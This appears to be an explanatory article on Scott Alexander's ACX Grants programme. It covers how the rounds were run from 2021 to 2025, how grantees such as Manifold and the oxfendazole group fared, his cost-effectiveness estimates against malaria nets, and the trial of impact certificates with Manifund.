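Under ACX Grants +, Alexander had sent applications to rich people and foundations just before Christmas, and few had replied by the time he announced his own awards. He knew of two projects that were likely to get money this way but did not have permission to name them. He was also introducing two other applicants to investors, because their projects were excellent but cost more than he could pay.

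ACX Grants ++ took longer. In January, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Resubmit And Summarize Your Proposals For Grants ++* that many applicants had given unclear instructions about publication or had changed their minds. The 656 applications also ran to 2,096 pages, so even if he had split them across ten posts, each post would have been over 200 pages long. He asked everyone still interested to write a new paragraph of at most 1,500 characters by 28 January, and allowed no changes after that.

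About 500 people had agreed to publication, but the two *ACX Grants ++* posts contain only 125 numbered entries. Alexander removed trolls, businesses with no charitable purpose and a few proposals he found objectionable. He left in projects he thought useless or certain to fail, so readers had to judge the proposals without the help of his evaluators. One entry came from a Turkish group that had persuaded 20 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, a change it expected to help about a million birds. Another came from someone who wanted $20,000 to spend a year increasing his own intelligence. A physicist hoped to work on AI alignment for two or three months. Michael Todhunter, who had already won $40,000 to automate testing of the fluids in which laboratories grow cells, wanted more because the grant would last him only a few months.

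The second post was out by 11 February, the date of its podcast version. A reader asked Alexander how many of the listed projects had found funding, but it was too early to tell.

### Three hundred lives

Alexander assessed the grants in a post on Astral Codex Ten on 9 February 2022. He wrote that the Against Malaria Foundation could have saved 300 people with $1.5 million, at $5,000 a life. If his grants did only half as much good, the loss would be 150 lives, roughly the number of people he knew. He found that loss hard to feel, and was more troubled by the thought that he could have given $10,000 each to 150 acquaintances with debts or medical bills.

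To match malaria nets, the oxfendazole grant had to do as much good as saving 30 lives, the lobbyist's grant 18, Manifold's four and the job search grant one. Many of the projects were likely to fail, so the successful ones had to do far better than this. If a tenth of the money went to projects that worked, they would have to save a life, or do something equally good, for every $500 they received. A better drug for hundreds of millions of children could conceivably do that, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether the $5,000 wiki about forecasting had.

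Alexander conceded that he had funded some projects because they were cool, made him look cool or suited his politics, and that these probably fell short of the benchmark. One winner replied on Astral Codex Ten that the comparison made them "really anxious" and wondered whether such pressure would lower the chance of success. When Alexander collected reports a year later for Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*, the winners rated their progress against their own expectations rather than the benchmark.

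### Who should run a grants programme

Anyone who starts a small-grants programme could instead give the money to GiveWell's charities or a large foundation. Alexander thought a programme made sense only if its founder had a comparative advantage in finding proposals, raising money or judging applications.

Alexander was most confident about finding proposals. He wrote that the large foundations lacked people to start new charities, most of all in AI alignment, then in animal welfare and the reform of science, and least in global development. He thought the chance of a foundation giving perhaps $10 million to one of his discoveries made the round worthwhile. A reader who had judged grants was sceptical of the foundations, arguing that funders always encourage people to apply because rejecting more applicants makes them look selective. If 7% of 1,000 applications are good and each needs $50,000,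 they cost $3.5 million, which is more than most small programmes have. But a foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars could fund all of them and still want more.

Alexander guessed that some donors who would not have trusted GiveWell or Open Philanthropy had trusted him with their money, but he had trouble thinking of many other people in his position. Donors gave $1.3 million through him, though that total does not show how much of it they would otherwise have given to something equally good.

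Alexander had the most doubts about judging grants himself, since foundations employ experienced professionals to do it. A donor might still have reason to do so if they were exceptionally able, had values that no foundation shared, or knew one field well, like the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently given grants for mathematics and science education. Alexander claimed some expertise in prediction markets but admitted that the few people who knew more tended to work for Open Philanthropy. Forecasting received only 2.4% of his money, and far more went to biology, where his guesses had hardly agreed with the experts'.

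A commenter argued that "comparative advantage" was the wrong test because it applies to resources that people cannot hand over, such as their time. A slow worker should still do the job at which they are least slow, because nobody else can use their hours. But a donor can hand over money, so if GiveWell chooses better in every field, the donor should give it everything, including the money for the field where its lead is smallest. This is right about money, but, as Todd had noted, foundation staff may not have time for small grants, so a less skilled judge can still be useful for those. The objection is weakest against finding proposals, because Alexander could not give GiveWell his readers. These points favour a programme that collects applications widely and leaves as much of the judging as possible to specialists, as he had done with AI.

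Another reader told him to stick to writing, which he was proven to be good at, and let someone else run the grants. Alexander gave most people similar advice. He said anyone who expected to judge carelessly or give in to feel-good causes should donate to existing charities, which he called "usually the right thing to do". He thought people with a real advantage and the will to work hard should try running a programme, and so should people who were undecided, because the possible benefits were very large and the downside was limited. By his own benchmark, however, wasting $250,000 would mean failing to save fifty lives.

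Two readers, Aaronson and Nuño Sempere, had already started programmes modelled on ACX Grants before this advice appeared, according to Chen. Sempere had won $10,000 for a search engine for forecasts. Alexander was planning a market in impact certificates, partly so that he would never have to run another round himself.

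## How the first grantees fared and how later rounds were run

In the autumn of 2022 Alexander sent the winners a form asking how their projects were going. Some of his emails bounced, so he asked for the missing replies on Astral Codex Ten. Late that year he published an entry for each of the 38 awards, plus entries for two projects that anonymous donors had funded through ACX Grants +. Grantees rated their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected".

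Their average rating on Astral Codex Ten was 6.5. Of the 33 ratings Alexander published, 24 were above 5 and five were below it. He thought applicants had either underestimated their chances, were now exaggerating their progress to look good, or had really done better than expected. It would be odd for people asking for money to underestimate their chances, though they may have been more modest in private than on the form. Exaggeration is easier to believe, since they were reporting to a donor who was planning another round. But Alexander also had reason to think things had gone well, because soon after his awards the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, had begun spending heavily on the kind of project he liked.

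The ratings are a poor guide to what the projects achieved, because each grantee judged against their own expectations. Nathan Young had promised to write forecasting questions for effective altruist organisations. He gave himself a 6, although he had shelved the project, with Alexander's approval, to do larger forecasting work. The advocacy group 1DaySooner gave itself a 5 for a survey on deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which it later finished and published as planned.

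### Money from other funders

By the end of 2022 Manifold had raised $2.4 million in grants and investment, the oxfendazole group had received $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy, and Legal Impact for Chickens had raised $800,000, more than ten times its award. Growth Teams, which advises poor countries on economic growth, had raised another $130,000. Together these four sums were about three times what Alexander's whole round had paid out. The FTX Future Fund had also funded several winners, including the team writing software for drug trials and the biosecurity centre at Stanford. Alexander hoped that his support had helped them raise this money, and wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this might be the programme's most important result, "since it moved more money than I did!"

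The grantees' later funding is weak evidence that Alexander's grants helped them get it. Alexander had chosen these projects because he and his evaluators found them promising, and other funders look for many of the same qualities, so those funders might have supported the projects anyway. The FTX money also reached his grantees when it was reaching much of the effective altruist movement. Alexander published no comparison between the winners and applicants who had narrowly missed an award, which would have been a better test. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so later grantees could not expect money from it.

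The evidence that publicity helped is slightly better. Several grantees told Alexander that exposure on the blog had mattered as much as the money, and some had found employees or expert advisers through it. This surprised him, because he had made little effort to publicise them, but Asparouhova's applicants had told her much the same about validation.

### Three years on

Alexander published a second set of reports, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, in June 2025. Twelve of the 38 winners had sent him nothing, perhaps because many of his requests had gone to spam folders, so he looked for public information about their work. Some of these projects were doing well. For example, he wrote that the Good Science Project's proposals for reforming the National Institutes of Health had influenced Congress. But another team, which was building a system to screen psychiatric drugs, had told him the year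 before that it was about to start a company, and he could find no sign of one.

Manifold was the clearest success. It had grown from about 10,000 markets in 2022 to more than 150,000, and its founders had also started a conference, a shared workspace, an AI coding company and Manifund. They had tried a dating site based on prediction markets, but it did not work at scale. Alexander doubted that a $20,000 grant entitled him to full credit for all this.

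Lars Doucet and Will Jarvis received a grant to build models for valuing land, which would make land value taxes easier to introduce. They turned the project into a company, Valuebase, with Sam Altman among its investors. Doucet later left to campaign for the tax. Growth Teams helped the Rwandan government develop call centres that serve foreign customers, and reported that this had contributed to 2,000 formal jobs since 2022, though that figure may include jobs that would have existed anyway.

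Legal Impact for Chickens had filed four lawsuits. One stopped a butcher in Washington from selling foie gras, and cruelty suits against a large chicken supplier and a dairy were still before the courts. The oxfendazole group had completed two early safety trials and several laboratory studies, and was collaborating on three trials in Peru, funded by the National Institutes of Health, to test the drug against different parasites. Three and a half years after the group received the largest award of the round, it was still unclear whether the drug would be approved.

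The two $60,000 projects that Alexander had found hard to compare were still hard to judge. Pedro Silva had finished most of his antibiotic simulations by late 2022 and rated his progress at 8, but he sent no report in 2025. Alice Evans had done research in more than a dozen countries and territories, advised the World Bank and given a TED talk. Her book was on track in 2022 to be published by Princeton, but she did not mention it in her 2025 report.

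Alexander was most critical of his $100,000 grant to RaDVaC, a group developing open-source vaccines. He found nothing on its website dated after 2022 and concluded that the group had made a good COVID-19 vaccine, failed to get it into use and mostly fizzled out. He thought he should have foreseen this. Seeds of Science, a journal for unconventional research, published about two dozen articles in 2023 and 2024 and closed in 2025, which was roughly what Alexander had expected from a very small grant. A researcher planning to study how the brain represents precision found the work harder than expected and returned the money. In 2022 he had rated his own progress at 1, the lowest score anyone gave.

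The Seattle campaign is harder to classify. The grantees wanted the city's primaries to use approval voting, in which voters may choose as many candidates as they like. After they qualified for the ballot, the City Council added a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Three council members said they hoped neither would pass. The instant-runoff proposal narrowly won, and Seattle will use it in 2027. Alexander asked whether this counted as a success, then in the same post listed the new system among his grantees' accomplishments. The campaign probably caused the change, but nobody had shown that the new system was an improvement.

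### Results in AI

Alexander had handed most of his AI applications to the LTFF, but several of his own grantees ended up working on AI. Michael Sklar had received $100,000 for software to check the designs of drug trials. His team made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed the software to American and European regulators. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, the team became convinced that powerful AI would arrive sooner than it had thought, and switched to AI safety, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. Sklar and a colleague later did interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic. Alexander "(almost) always approves" of such moves, but he wondered what would have become of the original project.

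The Australian lobbyist, Nathan Ashby, founded an organisation with two colleagues to get long-term risks considered in government policy. After changes of name and leadership it became Good Ancestors, which Alexander funded again in 2024 and 2025. It gave evidence on AI safety to an Australian Senate inquiry, where it was the only non-profit to testify in person. Alexander credited it with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety and, possibly, to extend tax deductions to some effective altruist causes. He thought this alone went "a substantial way to paying back the cost of all ACX Grants".

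This is a strong claim, since many other things influenced how seriously the government took the greatest AI risks. Alexander estimated that this had improved from the 50th to the 60th percentile of possible outcomes, but did not explain how he got the figures. A second grant and new leaders also contributed, so only part of the credit belongs to the first $90,000. He was wary because lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians are good at making people feel heard. Other funders had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention from better ones.

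The anonymous doctoral student who received $5,000 for job interviews became a professor and now leads AI safety research at what Alexander calls a good university. A candidate strong enough to get that job might well have got it without the grant. A politician Alexander had supported lost an election and went to work on AI policy at a think tank.

Luca De Leo, from Argentina, applied for funding to start a career in AI safety and was close to the kind of career applicant Alexander had hoped for in his call. An anonymous donor funded him through ACX Grants +, the option to have applications forwarded to other potential funders. In 2022 he was an intern at an AI charity incubator and told Astral Codex Ten he was 90% sure that filling in the form was "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do". By 2025 he was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.

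### Putting a value on the grants

In the same post of June 2025, Alexander tried to estimate whether the first two rounds had been worth their combined cost of about $3 million. He reasoned as follows:

1. The start-ups that came out of the grants were worth about $50 million.
2. A pre-seed investor, who funds a company at the very beginning, usually gets about 5% of it. On those terms ACX Grants would own shares worth $2.5 million.
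3. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups. If the other four-fifths did equally well, they were "worth" four times as much, or $10 million.

These total $12.5 million, about four times the cost. Alexander called the calculation a sanity check rather than a real number. The total is always a quarter of the start-ups' estimated value, so any error in that estimate makes the total wrong by the same proportion.

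The figure depends on three companies. Alexander valued Manifold at $22 million and Highway Pharmaceuticals at $5 million. Highway, a grantee's company, is testing drugs on cats before returning to human patients. His figures for Valuebase don't agree. The main text says it is "worth $14 million", but a footnote says it has raised $14 million, "suggesting a valuation in the mid 9 digits", which would mean several hundred million. He then puts the total for all three at $50–100 million. That is too high if Valuebase is worth $14 million, since the total would be $41 million, and far too low if it is worth $500 million. He probably meant eight digits. If Valuebase were worth $50 million, the three companies would be worth $77 million and all the grants about $19 million. He used the bottom of his range because the valuations were old and Manifold, the largest he was sure of, had struggled to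 find revenue.

The 5% share is also generous, because a company that raises more money usually issues new shares, which shrinks the early investors' portion. If each start-up had sold a fifth of itself in each of two later rounds, the 5% would have fallen to 3.2% and the estimate for all the grants to $8 million. ACX Grants took no shares, so the $2.5 million is only a measure of how much credit it might deserve.

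Alexander had no evidence that the charitable grants did as well as the start-ups. He noted that one company, Manifold, supplied much of the value, and without it the estimate falls from $12.5 million to $7 million. In the programme's favour, he pointed out that he had been aiming at charity and that any market value was a side effect. But market value reflects what investors expect to earn, which may have little to do with the good a project does. Valuebase could make a lot of money selling valuations without any city adopting a land value tax.

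The grants also have to do more good than spending the same money on malaria nets, which are themselves worth more than they cost. At $5,000 a life, $3 million spent on nets would have saved 600 people. Benefits of $12.5 million would exceed that only if a life were worth less than about $21,000. Alexander did not make this comparison. He concluded that the case for continuing was not obvious, but that he was leaning towards continuing.

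### What Alexander learned about choosing

Alexander was disappointed to find that people with recognised credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. His main example was Innovate Animal Ag, a second-round grantee that promotes technology to let egg producers avoid killing male chicks. Its founder had been to Yale and worked at Google, and Open Philanthropy already supported it. Several readers with interesting ideas had "ended up kind of floundering", though Manifold, which began as a scrappy start-up, was an exception. If the pattern is real, it weakens the case for a programme meant to find people whom others miss. But a project can do well without having needed the grant, and Alexander wondered whether his money had made as much difference to such an obvious choice. He was puzzled that Innovate Animal Ag did seem to need it.

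He also came to value speed. He once asked two or three teams about something he needed, and before some of the others had replied, Manifold's founders had built it and were pressing him to launch a trial. A funder can easily check how quickly an applicant answers emails before making a grant, but this is a less useful sign in fields where the process limits how fast anyone can work. One grantee spent three years getting a technical standard for labelling hazardous chemicals as far as peer review, which is normal for a standard, and oxfendazole has to go through every stage of testing however fast its developers work.

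Alexander was least sure about the science grants. Many grantees had published papers, but he could not tell whether the papers had led to any useful change. 1DaySooner's survey found broad support for infecting volunteers in vaccine trials, but he still did not know whether it would change anyone's mind. In almost every case where he had liked an idea but could not see how it would lead to useful results, he now thought his doubt had been correct. He also found that applicants who wrote well had done better, a finding he called "really self-serving" for a writer. These are all impressions he formed knowing how each project had turned out. A firmer test would compare the evaluators' original ratings with the results.

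### The plan to replace the grantmaker

Alexander first hoped to avoid choosing the next round's winners. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* (2022), he considered running the round through impact certificates, which work rather like shares in a charitable project. If a project needs $20,000, an investor provides the money and receives the certificate. If the project succeeds, a later funder may buy the certificate for, say, $60,000. If it fails, the investor gets nothing. At those prices, the investment is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in three. Investors do the predicting, and the funder only has to judge the results. In one version of the plan, Alexander would have promised perhaps $1 million in prizes, to be awarded a year later.

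The idea came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and from Buterin, one of the first round's donors. A co-founder of Manifund recalls in *What happened to impact markets* that the charity began in its present form with an explicit mandate to make impact markets happen, and suspects that Alexander "hated picking specific projects as winners himself". Alexander and Manifund ran a small trial with forecasting projects in 2023. Because a certificate resembles a share, they limited investment to people with at least $1 million or a high income. While it waited about six months for results, Manifund developed other ways to distribute donations.

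By the end of 2023 Alexander had settled on a hybrid in which he would choose grants himself, as before, and unsuccessful applicants could then offer their projects to investors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he committed $250,000 of his own money and had Manifund handle the administration, which spared him a repeat of his trouble with banks. The table shows how the main features changed over the three rounds.

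| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 656 | 351 | 654 |
| Awards | 38 | 34 | 42 |
| Share funded | 5.8% | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| Alexander's planned contribution | $250,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| AI safety applications | Sent to the LTFF | Steered towards investors | Judged with AI specialists |
| Payments | Alexander and the Centre for Effective Altruism | Manifund | Manifund |

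The 2024 market also partly replaced ACX Grants ++ by presenting projects that Alexander had not funded to the public. About 140 applicants qualified and were interested, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened, and the number later reached 53. This time anyone could invest, but to comply with securities law, Manifund paid profits only as credit to give to other charities. Investors therefore could not gain personally, which removed much of their reason to be careful.

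Certificates also handle dangerous projects badly. An investor can lose no more than the price of the certificate, however much damage the project does, so a project with a large possible benefit can still look attractive even if its possible harm is larger. According to posts collected in the archive page *Manifund*, Alexander thought this problem was especially serious in AI safety and in building the effective altruist movement. He still steered applications in those fields towards the market, because he found them hard to judge and had conflicts of interest. He promised to screen out dangerous projects first, and to discourage later funders from rewarding any project that could have caused harm. The screening required some of the advance judgment that certificates were supposed to make unnecessary.

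Judging results was also difficult. Alexander had promised to assess the 2024 certificates by the same standard as new applications, but he admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* that this made little sense for projects that already had a track record. He considered asking experts what the results were worth, or disguising finished projects as new ones. He still had not dealt with the certificates when he announced the 2025 awards. Manifund's co-founder concluded that small trials "didn't pan out" because good investors are scarce and the sums are too small to justify the complexity. The co-founder still thinks the idea could work on a large scale, but suggests that many charitable founders could simply start companies and sell ordinary shares.

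### The 2025 round

For 2025, Alexander planned to replace some grants with agreements giving ACX Grants, as an institution, a claim on shares in the grantee's start-up. Other grantees would promise such a claim if their project ever became a company. He explained on Astral Codex Ten that some earlier grantees had become valuable, and that he wanted to use any profits for future rounds. Applicants could opt out, even if only because the agreement made them nervous.

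He also formalised the network of 2021 by creating separate forms for donors, venture capitalists, other foundations, evaluators and professionals offering free services. The forms for investors and foundations served the same purpose as ACX Grants +, finding people willing to look at projects that suited them better than Alexander. About 100 people who volunteered as evaluators or consultants were never needed. Those he used included three of his first grantees: Chen, Sempere and Trevor Klee, who runs Highway Pharmaceuticals. Evaluators could also win grants. Gurevich's company, which makes germ-killing lamps, and Sempere's disaster-forecasting team each received $50,000, and Alexander brought in an outside funder for both because of the conflict of interest.

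Some applicants wanted only Alexander's endorsement, which previous grantees had found very useful. He told them to apply for $1, but warned that this might be harder to get than $5,000. An endorsement costs him almost no money, so he could easily give too many and make them worthless.

*ACX Grants Results 2025* describes 39 awards totalling $1.645 million, almost exactly what Alexander had awarded in 2021. The biggest change was that, with three specialist evaluators, he now funded AI projects himself, including research on political bias in chatbots and on whether AI systems can accurately report how they make decisions. Applicants still filled in a short form, and Alexander still invited projects in almost any field and asked winners for little more than a brief report every few years.

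Alexander expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no post from the first months of 2026 that announces a round or collects new reports from grantees. 1DaySooner, one of the first winners, was still using the blog to recruit that spring, when it advertised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* for someone to lead its policy work on clinical trials.
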